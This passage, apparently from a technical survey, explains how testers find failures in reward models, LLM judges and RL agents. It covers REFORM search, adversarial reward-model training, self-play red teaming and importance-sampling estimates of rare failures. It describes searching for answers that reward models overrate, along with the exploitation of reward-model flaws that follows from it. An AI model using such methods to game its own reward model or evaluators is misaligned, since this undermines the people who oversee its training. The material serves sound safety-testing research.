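Here y is the answer so far, [y,t] is the same answer with t added, and π(t | x,y) is the policy's probability for t. The second term keeps the text readable by favouring likely tokens, and α sets its weight. The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would favour unlikely tokens, but the published code favours likely ones. The code also draws the token at random, giving better choices a higher probability, instead of always taking the best.

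In this made-up example, the prompt is a question about how to get red wine out of a carpet, the answer so far is "Blot the stain with a", and α is 1.

| Next token | Policy's probability | Log probability | Reward with this token | Search score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.50 | −0.69 | 2.0 | −2.69 |
| damp | 0.30 | −1.20 | 1.4 | −2.60 |
| white | 0.12 | −2.12 | 0.3 | −2.42 |
| soft | 0.06 | −2.81 | 1.2 | −4.01 |
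| paper | 0.02 | −3.91 | −0.2 | −3.71 |

The policy alone would most likely write "clean", and the reward alone would select "paper". The search picks "white", which has the highest combined score, then repeats the process with the longer answer. All five tokens can lead to sensible advice, so if the finished answer scores badly, the reward model is probably wrong.

To find bad answers with high scores, Pathmanathan and Huang train another policy on the same dataset with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. This policy proposes tokens typical of bad answers, and the search favours those that raise the reward.

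The reward model was trained to score complete answers, so its score for a partial answer is only a rough guide to the final score. To get a better estimate, the tester would have to complete the answer many times at every step. Even scoring partial answers directly takes 1,000 reward-model evaluations for a 200-token answer, whereas a critic estimates a state's value in one evaluation.

### What the search found

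Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two public sets of preference pairs, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless (about 43,000 training pairs) and PKU BeaverTails (about 75,000). They built the reward models and policies from Mistral 7B, a fairly small language model. In the two baselines, a larger language model rewrote each answer either at random or by changing a named attribute that might affect the score. Neither baseline used the reward model to choose the wording.

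The evaluation used 512 test pairs from each dataset to measure how readable the new answers were and how often they reversed the reward model's ranking. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether each new answer was about as harmful or harmless as the original.

REFORM was clearly better than the baselines at finding good answers with low scores, but only about as good at finding bad answers with high scores. It also found these overrated answers for a smaller share of prompts than it found underrated ones. Pathmanathan and Huang link this lower coverage to the shortlist of five tokens. With ten or more tokens, the search found more overrated answers, but they were harder to read. The baselines had only one attempt per answer, so more attempts might have improved their results too.

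The search is weaker at finding overrated bad answers, but these matter more for safety. They are like state C, the bend where the critic's estimate is high even though a crash is likely. A language model trained for high scores will tend to move towards such answers and away from underrated good ones.

### Retraining on the failures

They then used the generated answers to retrain the reward model. They took the 5 per cent of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence training most, and generated a good and a bad variant for each. In the new training pairs, the good variant was preferred to the original rejected answer, and the original preferred answer was preferred to the bad variant.

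The method is supposed to keep only variants that reverse the ranking. But the reported training sets grew by 10 per cent, the increase expected if every variant was kept. Either the filter removed nothing, or the figures include the variants it removed.

Retraining from scratch lowered accuracy on ordinary test pairs only slightly, from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on Helpful-Harmless and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on BeaverTails, or three and about nine pairs out of 512. Continuing to train the existing model on only the new pairs lowered accuracy on BeaverTails to 51.5 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Repairing a reward model this way therefore requires a full training run.

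Pathmanathan and Huang tested robustness with Mistral 7B and the larger Qwen 2.5 14B. They had another language model alter the preferred test answers by making them wordier, or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. The retrained reward models lost less accuracy on average than ordinary ones. They also did better than models trained with RRM, a rival method whose training set was eight times the size of the original. Results were slightly worse for capitalisation.

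These four changes resemble some of what REFORM generates. The paper describes one generated example as wordy and another as having capitalised harmful words. The tests therefore provide little evidence about very different kinds of failure, and Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the retrained model is robust to every rewording.

### Who decides that an answer is good?

A low score is a mistake only if the answer is good. REFORM relies on the policy for good answers, but the policy and the reward model come from the same base model and learned from the same preference pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang also suggest a version that avoids training a separate policy by using the reward model to steer an ordinary language model towards good answers. Both the low score and the grounds for calling the answer good would then come from the reward model.

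Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 provided an outside check in the first experiment, but the retraining used the generated answers without one. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label these answers first.

The shampoo example shows why this would help. The judges rated only harmfulness, on a scale that gives refusals the best grade. The generated refusal fits that standard, but it rambles, contains made-up words, and turns down a mostly harmless request. A person who wanted a useful answer would probably rank it below the glitter answer, so its low score may be partly right.

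Errors that the models share are a bigger problem. Suppose some of them rate an answer as reliable whenever it cites many sources, even invented ones. The tester will then learn different things about a bad answer with invented sources, depending on which models overrate it.

| Which models overrate the answer | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reward model only | The search can find the answer, and the judge confirms that it is bad |
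| Policy and judge | The reward model's low score looks like a mistake, and retraining teaches it to overrate such answers |
| Policy, reward model and judge | The high score looks correct, so the tester misses the failure |

When the policy and judge are wrong but the reward model is right, the search makes the reward model worse. Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes, but recent studies have found that language models often make the same ones.

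### Errors that judges share

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of safety preferences. The three judges chose the preferred answer 71 per cent of the time on average, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.60. If two judges both have that accuracy and correlation, the chance that they are wrong together is

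0.29² + 0.60 × 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.21

When the two judges agree, they are right about 75 per cent of the time, not much better than one judge alone. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong only 8 per cent of the time, and they would be right in 86 per cent of the cases where they agreed.

Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

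Here n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. By this measure, the three judges provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from five smaller models had an average correlation of only 0.21, but still provided just as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones.

The mistakes of more accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. On RewardBench, a general test of preference judgements, the same three leading models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since a wrong label causes every judge that answers correctly to be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10 per cent of the labels hardly changed the correlation between judges' errors, but they ran that check on the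 panel of ten weaker judges, whose errors far outnumber any wrong labels.

The pattern also appears when models answer questions themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

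A judge can also favour a model because the two are similar. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers correct on 71 per cent of questions and a large Llama model's on 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. Judges tended to favour models that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

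A tester could try a different kind of judge, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of one specialised decision model's confident errors. Hossain and colleagues had more success mixing strong and weak judges. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the effective number on the safety pairs from 2.0 to 3.1, and the accuracy of a majority vote from 67 to 71 per cent.

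### Using a second reward model

Another way to get a second opinion during the search is to use a second reward model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that the target reward model R₁ rates highly and a second one, R₂, rates poorly. For each answer, this adversary earns

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T

R₁ − C otherwise

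The threshold T is the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt, and C is a penalty large enough to make the second case always worse. The weight λ was between 8 and 12, so once an answer passes the threshold, most of the adversary's reward comes from how low R₂ scores it.

Suppose λ is 10 and T is 0. A bad answer that scores 2 with R₁ and −1 with R₂ earns the adversary 12. If R₂ also wrongly scores it 2, the adversary earns −18, so it learns to avoid such answers. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss failures when all the reward models overrate an answer.

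The method worked well on three leading reward models. The table shows how often each type of judge agreed that the adversary's answer was worse than an answer the target had scored lower.

| Target reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The attacks exposed a different flaw in each target. Skywork gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron did the same for long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron 340B did so for answers without punctuation.

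A tester who relied on Llama 405B would have rejected most of the real failures in Llama-Nemotron. Part of the gap between Llama 405B and the human raters may come from a strict rule that the judge had to prefer the same answer whichever order the answers were shown in. But the same rule applied to DeepSeek-R1, which agreed with people far more often, and Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial answers may also have fooled the language-model judges. People rated only 50 answers per method, so their figures are uncertain by several points, but the gap is far too large for this to explain it.

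Disagreement between reward models, like disagreement among critics in control tasks, is useful only in some cases. In a simulation where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, the size of the disagreement had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative one for the adversary's answers (−0.70). A large disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but small differences don't help a tester rank ordinary answers.

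Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the adversary's answers to the training data as rejected answers and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the new reward model improved for two to three times as many steps before they began to exploit its flaws. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. The method searches only for bad answers that the reward model scores too high, which REFORM finds less reliably, and not for good answers that it scores too low.

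### When the attacker and the target are the same model

In red teaming, testers attack a language model to make it misbehave. They often use another language model to write the attacks, which may be a copy of the target. A copy could have the same blind spots, but its reward usually comes from a judge that scores the target's actual replies. This makes it a learned adversary, even when attacker and target share one network, and the judge's independence matters here too.

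In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one network to play both attacker and target, with a separate model as judge. For comparison, they trained an attacker against a fixed target, and it used a single tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks. The shared network used no tactic more than 30 per cent of the time, and its attacks were 17.8 per cent more diverse in meaning. The changing target probably explains much of this difference, because an attacker has to change tactics once the target learns to resist the current one.

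Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against using one network as both attacker and target. They argue that training it for two opposed goals can mix up the goals, and that the attacker may refuse to write attacks because the target is learning to refuse. They trained separate networks, then measured how often a fixed set of attacks still worked on the target.

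| How they trained the target, Qwen 2.5 7B | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 31.6% |
| Shared network, from Liu and colleagues | 16.8% |
| Separate networks, closest to Liu and colleagues' method | 14.9% |
| Separate networks, judge compares two answers | 4.7% |
| The same, but the attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1% |
| The same as the 4.7% version, but the judge scores each answer alone | 14.1% |

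Separating the networks explains little of the improvement. In the closest comparison, the attack success rate fell only from 16.8 to 14.9 per cent. The judge's scoring method had a much larger effect. The rate was 14.1 per cent when the judge scored answers one at a time and 4.7 per cent when it compared them. Training the attacker made little difference on this test, but on another set of attacks it cut the success rate from 16.6 to 8.5 per cent. These figures measure the safety of the finished target, so they are only indirect evidence of how many weaknesses each attacker found.

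An independent attacker also has to be capable enough to find the target's failures. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A copy of the target has the same general ability, while every separate attacker available may be weaker than a developer's strongest model. A copy of that model could therefore find more failures, even if it shares some blind spots.

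In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) started their attacker from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a range of models, including GPT-5.5 itself. In early trials with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even though the target was learning too. Training against several targets encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. When the researchers replayed attacks from an early run with nine targets, those that worked on one model didn't always work on the others.

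The finished attacker succeeded in more scenarios from a public red-teaming contest than the human contestants did. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that it misses. For some tasks, they avoided the risk of a mistaken judge by using a simple program to check whether the target had broken its instructions, for instance by revealing a secret number.

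## Training a separate predictor of failure

A tester who doesn't trust the agent's critic can train another network to predict when the agent will fail. This network is trained on records of which episodes ended badly, so it won't necessarily repeat the critic's mistakes. But it needs many examples of failure, which are scarce when the agent is good.

### The cost of random testing

The simplest way to look for failures is to draw starting conditions at random, as they would occur in use, and run the agent from each. If the agent fails with probability p per episode, the first failure takes 1/p episodes on average. The chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is

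(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs about 3/p episodes.

Uesato and colleagues' driving agent typically crashed once in 2.7 hours of random trials. They also trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet, and the median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would have a 91 per cent chance of seeing no fall. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the tester would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the roughly 275,000 used to train the agent.

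Measuring the failure rate takes longer still. The standard error is about 1/√(pn) of the rate, so reducing it to 10 per cent of the rate takes around 100 failures, or 11 million episodes for the humanoid. For self-driving cars, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the distance needed at billions of miles in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, which is impractical even in simulation. Liu and Feng (2024) point out in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that traffic scenes also have many variables, so the rare dangerous combinations are hard to find.

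### Using the failures of weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues took their examples of failure from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. For each training episode they recorded the starting condition x, the outcome C (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise), and a description θ of the agent at that point. θ held the stage of training and, where it applied, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions. They left out the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often, and trained a network f to minimise

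loss = −[C log f(x,θ) + (1 − C) log(1 − f(x,θ))]

The output f(x,θ) is the predicted probability of failure. The examples came from episodes that had already been run for training, so no new episodes were needed. The examples also didn't need human labels, unlike those for Du and Driggs-Campbell's classifier of dangerous highway states.

In the driving task, x was a list of 12 numbers describing the shape of the track, and a failure was any collision with a wall. In the humanoid task, x was a standing pose, and a failure was a fall. Every pose came from a run in which another agent had stayed upright, so the falls were probably avoidable.

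To see why old failures help, suppose the true probability of failure is a product:

f*(x,θ) = g(x) h(θ)

Here g(x) is the difficulty of the start and h(θ) is the weakness of the version. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it supplies 100 times as many examples for learning g. The network may estimate h badly for the final agent, but the error multiplies all its predictions by the same factor, so the ranking of starts doesn't change.

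The function f* is also the value function of an imagined adversary that chooses only the starting condition, earns 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't, and applies no discount. The agent's critic is a different network that predicts the reward used in training, usually with a discount. If the agent's reward is 1 for finishing a lap and 0 otherwise, the true values of the two functions add up to 1, but the networks' estimates may not.

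At bend C, where the critic is badly wrong, a failure predictor could do better if earlier versions of the agent had often crashed on similar bends. But the agent rarely met bends of that shape in training, so there may be few such crashes to learn from.

### Finding one failure

To find a single failure, Uesato and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Draw 1,000 random starting conditions (10,000 for the humanoid).
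2. Compute the predicted probability of failure for each.
3. Run the agent from the start with the highest prediction.
4. If the agent succeeds, repeat with a new random set.

With a perfect predictor, the fastest way to find a failure would be to pick the most dangerous starting condition and run the agent from it until it failed. A trained predictor may be wrong about the starting condition it ranks highest, so the tester draws a new set of candidates each time to avoid repeating the same false alarm forever.

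They compared this with random testing and with replaying past failures. Replaying runs the final agent from every start that had caused a failure in training, most recent first. The table gives the median and range, over five agents per task, of the average number of episodes needed to find a failure.

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
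| Replay of past failures | No failures found | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |

These 2018 results show that the predictor saved a lot of time, even though only about one in 33 of the starts chosen for the humanoid made it fall. In the median case, finding a fall took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, or about 76 minutes including the time to train the predictor.

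With ten times as many candidates to choose from, the search was typically 1.7 times faster in driving and 2.4 times faster for the humanoid. This suggests that the highest predictions were fairly reliable.

Replaying past failures is simple and often much better than random testing, but it found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents. That agent had learned to handle every start that had once made it fall, yet it still fell from others. The driving agents had trained on harder tracks than those used in the test, so fewer than 20 of their past failures were on tracks that could appear in the test, and none caused another crash. A predictor can do better because it also scores new starts that resemble the old failures.

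### Estimating the failure rate

Running the agent mostly from dangerous starts makes it look worse than it is. To correct for this, the tester can use importance sampling, which gives each result a weight. Suppose start x occurs with probability P(x) in normal use, but the tester chooses it with probability q(x). The estimated failure rate from n episodes is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xₜ) Cₜ, where w(x) = P(x)/q(x)

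If the tester chooses a start ten times as often as it occurs naturally, each failure from it counts for a tenth. The expected value of one term in the sum is

Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · f*(x) = Σ P(x) f*(x) = p

The q(x) cancels, so the estimate is unbiased: its average over many repeated tests is the true rate. The only condition is that q(x) is above zero for every start that can occur and lead to a failure. If q(x) is zero for such a start, that start never enters the sum, and the estimate is too low by P(x)f*(x) on average.

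The predictions don't have to be accurate for this to hold. Their accuracy affects how much the estimate varies from one test to the next. The variance of one term is

Σ P(x)² f*(x)/q(x) − p²

This is smallest when q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f*(x). Uesato and colleagues therefore used the square root of the predicted probability:

1. Draw a random start and keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise discard it without running the agent.
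2. Run the agent from each start that remains. Record 1/√f(x) for a failure and 0 for a success.
3. Average the recorded numbers and multiply by Z, the average of √f(x) over a large random set of starts.

Discarding starts and computing Z require only evaluating the predictor. If all the predictions are too high by the same factor, that factor cancels between the second and third steps.

Suppose 1 per cent of starts are risky and fail 10 per cent of the time, while the rest fail 0.01 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.11 per cent. With perfect predictions, the square roots are 0.316 and 0.01, so

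Z = 0.01 × 0.316 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0131

Risky starts make up 0.00316/0.0131, or about 24 per cent, of the episodes the tester runs. The failure rate rises to 2.4 per cent, about 22 times the natural rate. A failure has a weight of 0.041 if it came from a risky start and 1.31 if it came from an ordinary one.

Sampling in proportion to f* itself would produce even more failures, but it would make the estimate less precise.

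| How the tester chooses starts | Risky starts as a share of episodes | Failures per 10,000 episodes | Episodes for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 11 | 91,000 |
| In proportion to √f* | 24% | 243 | 14,000 |
| In proportion to f* | 91% | 910 | 91,000 |

The method in the last row finds 83 times as many failures as random testing but needs just as many episodes, because it rarely runs ordinary starts, which account for 9 per cent of all failures in normal use. When an ordinary start fails, its weight of 11 makes the estimate jump. Even with the square root, finding 22 times as many failures reduces the number of episodes needed only 6.5-fold.

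Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of the true rate in 95 per cent of repeated tests. They found the true rates by running 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed from 11,000 to 750 in driving, about 14 times fewer, and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid, or 34 times fewer. These savings are much smaller than those for finding one failure, because a rate has to include every kind of failure.

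They also used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of a humanoid agent. The choice mattered because later versions weren't always more reliable than earlier ones. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not tell them apart. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

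### Do earlier failures predict later ones?

The method assumes that the final agent fails in much the same way as its predecessors. The accurate failure rate estimates are some evidence for this in the two tasks, because they would have been poor if the predictor had ranked many of the failing starts as safe. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not be enough for an agent whose failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

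Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tried the method on a simulated car that had to brake for an obstacle. Their main results were good, but they report, without giving figures, that the predictor's quality varied a good deal with how training had gone. Agents don't improve steadily, so a recent version's failures may not help much in predicting the final version's.

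In the simpler of their two tasks, only the car's speed varied. The other task added a patch of road with different friction. For comparison, they fitted a probability distribution to the same past failures and drew new starting conditions from it. The table shows the number of episodes per failure, averaged over 100 failures.

| Method | Speed only | Speed and road patch |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 10,738 | 22,252 |
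| Failure predictor | 6 | 36 |
| Distribution of past failures | 3,991 | 4 |
| Both, updated with new failures | 3 | 5 |

The fitted distribution did poorly in the first task, which Vardhan and Sztipanovits attribute to its training failures being far from the final agent's. The predictor learned from the same records and still needed only six episodes. It also learned from successes, so it may have learned a general pattern, such as higher speeds being more dangerous, that held for the final agent too. Using both methods and refitting the distribution after new failures gave good results in both tasks.

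Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, tested the assumption more directly. They trained adversaries that interfere at every step, which a predictor based only on the starting condition can't do, and reused what the adversaries had learned from earlier systems. In one series of tests, a car's blind spot shrank from 30 to 6 degrees across versions, so each version failed in some of the same situations as the last. Reusing the earlier solutions cut the training needed for some versions more than tenfold.

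Another series of experiments used equally capable agents in gridworlds with different layouts, where the failures had less in common. Here the same method needed more training than starting from scratch. When Corso and Kochenderfer let it learn how to translate situations from one system to another, it reduced the training needed by up to half. Old failures can therefore slow a search if the tester applies them unchanged to a system that fails differently.

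### When a new failure gets a prediction near zero

Suppose one start in 1,000 in the worked example is now a bend like C, where the agent crashes nine times in ten. These bends raise the true failure rate from 0.11 to 0.20 per cent. Earlier versions of the agent never crashed on them, and the predictor gives each bend a failure probability of one in a million.

The square root of that is 0.001, so only about one episode in 13,000 starts at such a bend. In a test of 1,000 episodes, there is a 93 per cent chance that none does. The tester then reports about 0.11 per cent, close to half the true rate. If one episode does start there and the agent crashes, that crash has a weight of 13, and the estimate jumps to about 1.4 per cent. The average over many tests is still right, but a tester usually runs only one, and its result will probably be too low. If the prediction were exactly zero, no number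 of episodes would correct the estimate.

The results may not show that a tester has missed some failures. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved this for a simple case where failures occur at both ends of a bell curve. Suppose a system fails whenever some measurement is more than four standard deviations from its mean, and the tester samples around the upper limit. Finding a failure at the lower end would then require a draw eight standard deviations from the centre of the samples, which practically never happens. The tester therefore reports half the true failure rate, with a small standard error.

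Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel. If these find at least several failures, the tester uses the estimate from the random tests, and otherwise the one based on the predictor. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone. In the example above, 1,000 random episodes would produce two failures on average, about one of them from the new kind of bend. But the humanoid falls so rarely that a practical number of random tests would probably find no failures, so the safeguard offers little protection there.

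Another safeguard is to mix some random starts into the sample:

q(x) = (1 − ε) q_f(x) + ε P(x)

Here q_f is the distribution based on the predictor, and ε is the share of random starts. Every start that occurs in normal use then has a nonzero probability, and no weight can exceed 1/ε. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this limit to derive a guaranteed bound on the failure rate. With ε at 0.1, though, a new kind of failure for which the predictor outputs zero appears only a tenth as often as in random testing.

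The predictor can also be designed to lean towards predicting failure. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues used one that compares each start with its 32 nearest neighbours in the training data and gives a higher probability of failure when they are all far away. Arief and colleagues trained a classifier that is biased towards labelling starts as dangerous, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate. This limit assumes that making a dangerous scene worse in any respect never makes it safe, which is reasonable for the speed of a braking car but not for many other variables.

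### Later methods in driving and robotics

Outside testers often have no records of a car's training. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead uses a model of a human driver to stand in for the tested car. At each moment, for each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make, the method multiplies the manoeuvre's natural probability by the chance that it would cause the driver model to crash. The simulator makes the most threatening vehicle behave dangerously more often, and the tester reweights the results to account for this.

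This works well for dangers that self-driving cars share with human drivers, but the cars may also fail where a person would have no trouble. Liu and colleagues, who describe a newer version of the method, cite a study in which over 90 per cent of self-driving crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They therefore combine the method with a fixed test of basic skills in both ordinary and risky situations.

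Searches for failures in commercial driving software still tend to converge on a few kinds. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found collisions in software that fails far less often than standard driver models, but lists this lack of variety as an unsolved problem.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains the predictor on the current policy's episodes and collects new ones after each update. This reduces the dependence on earlier policies, but the current policy must still fail often enough for the predictor to learn from its failures. The paper's four-legged robot failed about once in 2,800 simulated episodes, nearly 40 times as often as the humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested.

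They also tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. The predictor learned from 99 labelled episodes, and the team then ran 50 weighted trials. Unequal weights make such trials less informative, which the effective sample size measures:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The figure for these trials was 12.4. The original policy had an estimated failure rate of 11.2 per cent (95 per cent interval 6.2 to 16.7). Further training on scenes chosen with the predictor, together with a rule for switching between the old and new policies, lowered the estimate to 3.7 per cent.

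The same predictor chose the training scenes, decided when to switch policies and chose the test trials. If it wrongly ranked a scene as safe, that scene would rarely appear in training or in the test. He and colleagues do mix in random scenes, but 50 trials are unlikely to include such a failure. The effective sample size wouldn't reveal it either, because it is calculated only from the scenes that the team ran.

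Some predictors use part of the agent itself. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) adds a small network that reads the internal features of a frozen robot policy and learns from real outcomes. The network could reveal signs of failure that are present in the policy's features but don't affect its actions. But it can't correct a confusion already in the features.

### Later methods for language models

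In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimated how often language models fail at easy arithmetic problems. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for names and numbers, giving around 100,000 versions. The failures were spread very unevenly. In one template about juggling balls, 82 per cent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7.

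They started with random versions, found which values appeared in the failures, and sampled those values more often in the next round. After ten rounds they mixed in 10 to 50 per cent random versions and reweighted the results. This method learns from the tested model's failures and needs no weaker predecessor. Uesato and colleagues had ruled out a similar approach for the humanoid because its failures were too rare, but the language models failed more often and each blank had a limited set of values.

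For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer answers than random testing for the same precision. No other template gave more than about a 17-fold reduction, and the method gave almost none where failures were more common and more widely spread. Kim and colleagues also scored the majority vote of several answers, which removes many random mistakes and makes the remaining failures easier to predict.

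Even with a fixed prompt, a language model may produce a harmful answer only once in many millions of attempts. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that a predictor trained on ordinary answers would have too few examples to learn from, since an event with probability one in a billion occurs about once per billion answers. They instead change the model's parameters to make a chosen event more likely, then sample from the altered model. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

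Yang and colleagues deliberately create a weaker version of the model instead of relying on one left over from training. Their method needs no examples of the event, only a smooth score that increases as the model gets closer to producing it. The altered model may still miss some of the ways the event can happen, so they monitor the effective sample size and limit how far the model can move from the original. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including the cost of altering the model. They chose events such as the presence of particular words because they could establish the true probabilities independently.

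## Failures that the agent's value estimate does not show

A failure predictor misses new kinds of failure because it has no examples of them. The agent's own critic can miss failures because a network that confuses a dangerous state with a safe one may both choose the wrong action there and give the state a high value.

### When two states have the same features

When the policy and the critic share a network, its shared layers turn a state s into a list of numbers φ(s), known as features. Separate final layers then use the features to choose an action and to estimate the value:

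π(s) = g(φ(s))

V(s) = h(φ(s))

Suppose a driving agent takes gentle bends at full speed, and its shared layers produce the same features for a gentle bend s₁ and a tightening bend s₂. Four things follow:

1. Because φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the final layers receive the same input at both bends.
2. The agent takes both bends at full speed, which is safe at s₁ and fatal at s₂.
3. The value estimates are equal, and so are any Q-values and action probabilities.
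4. Any score calculated from these numbers is the same for both bends, so no search over the score can separate the safe one from the fatal one.

A tester needs a score that uses information beyond the features the critics already use. Searching for longer, combining the numbers in a cleverer way, or adding more critics that use the same features doesn't help. The temporal-difference error, for example, includes the real reward, so it differs between the bends once the car has crashed at s₂. In a board game, a program can use the rules to work out later positions, and one of those may have features that show the danger.

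Two states rarely have exactly the same features unless the agent's observations are also the same, as when it can't observe road grip. A fair test wouldn't count that as a weakness of the agent, because the weakness is losing a difference that the observations contain. When the agent does lose such a difference, the features are usually almost equal, not identical. If they differ by 0.01 and the value estimate changes by at most 2 per unit of difference, the two estimates differ by at most 0.02. Estimates for ordinary safe bends may vary by more than that.

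Training does little to preserve a difference that appears in few positions. Suppose that in one position in 10,000, a critic estimates a 99 per cent chance of winning when the position is really lost. The logarithmic loss that failure predictors use is −log 0.01 = 4.6 for that position, but the mistake adds only 0.0005 to the average loss over all positions.

A critic can also overrate a fatal state when its features differ between that state and a safe one, because its final layers convert those features into the wrong value. A small network trained on real outcomes, like the one that takes a frozen robot policy's features as input, could then use the critic's features to tell the two states apart.

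Finally, a critic's values can be accurate for a different problem from the one being tested. In the gridworld where an adversary misreports the agent's position, every value was exact, but only for an agent that observes its true position.

| Why the estimate is high | What could reveal the failure |
|---|---|
| The fatal state has the same features as a safe one | Real outcomes, or a judge that uses different features |
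| The features differ, but the critic misreads them | Either of these, or a new network trained on the same features and real outcomes |
| The critic is right about a different problem | Real outcomes, or new values calculated for the problem being tested |

### Choosing 100 positions out of 10,000

A made-up example shows how such failures affect a search. A tester has 10,000 positions and can run only 100 trials. The agent fails in 50 of them despite an estimate of 0.99. Another 1,000 have lower estimates, and the remaining 8,950 are safe and also have an estimate of 0.99.

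If the tester tries the positions with the lowest estimates, all 100 trials go to the group of 1,000, and none of the 50 failures turns up. If the tester chooses at random, each trial has a 0.5 per cent chance of hitting one of them, and the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ = 0.39

| How the tester chooses the 100 positions | Chance of finding at least one of the 50 failures |
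|---|---|
| Lowest estimates | 0% |
| 50 lowest estimates and 50 at random | 22% |
| At random from all 10,000 | 39% |
| At random from those with an estimate of 0.99 | 43% |

The last row describes a tester who already suspects that the failures have high estimates. This tester does only slightly better than one who chooses from everything, because a good agent has high estimates almost everywhere. The low-value search may still find other failures among the 1,000, so the tester might reasonably split the trials. But even random choice needs about 600 trials for a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the 50.

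### Training an adversary against KataGo

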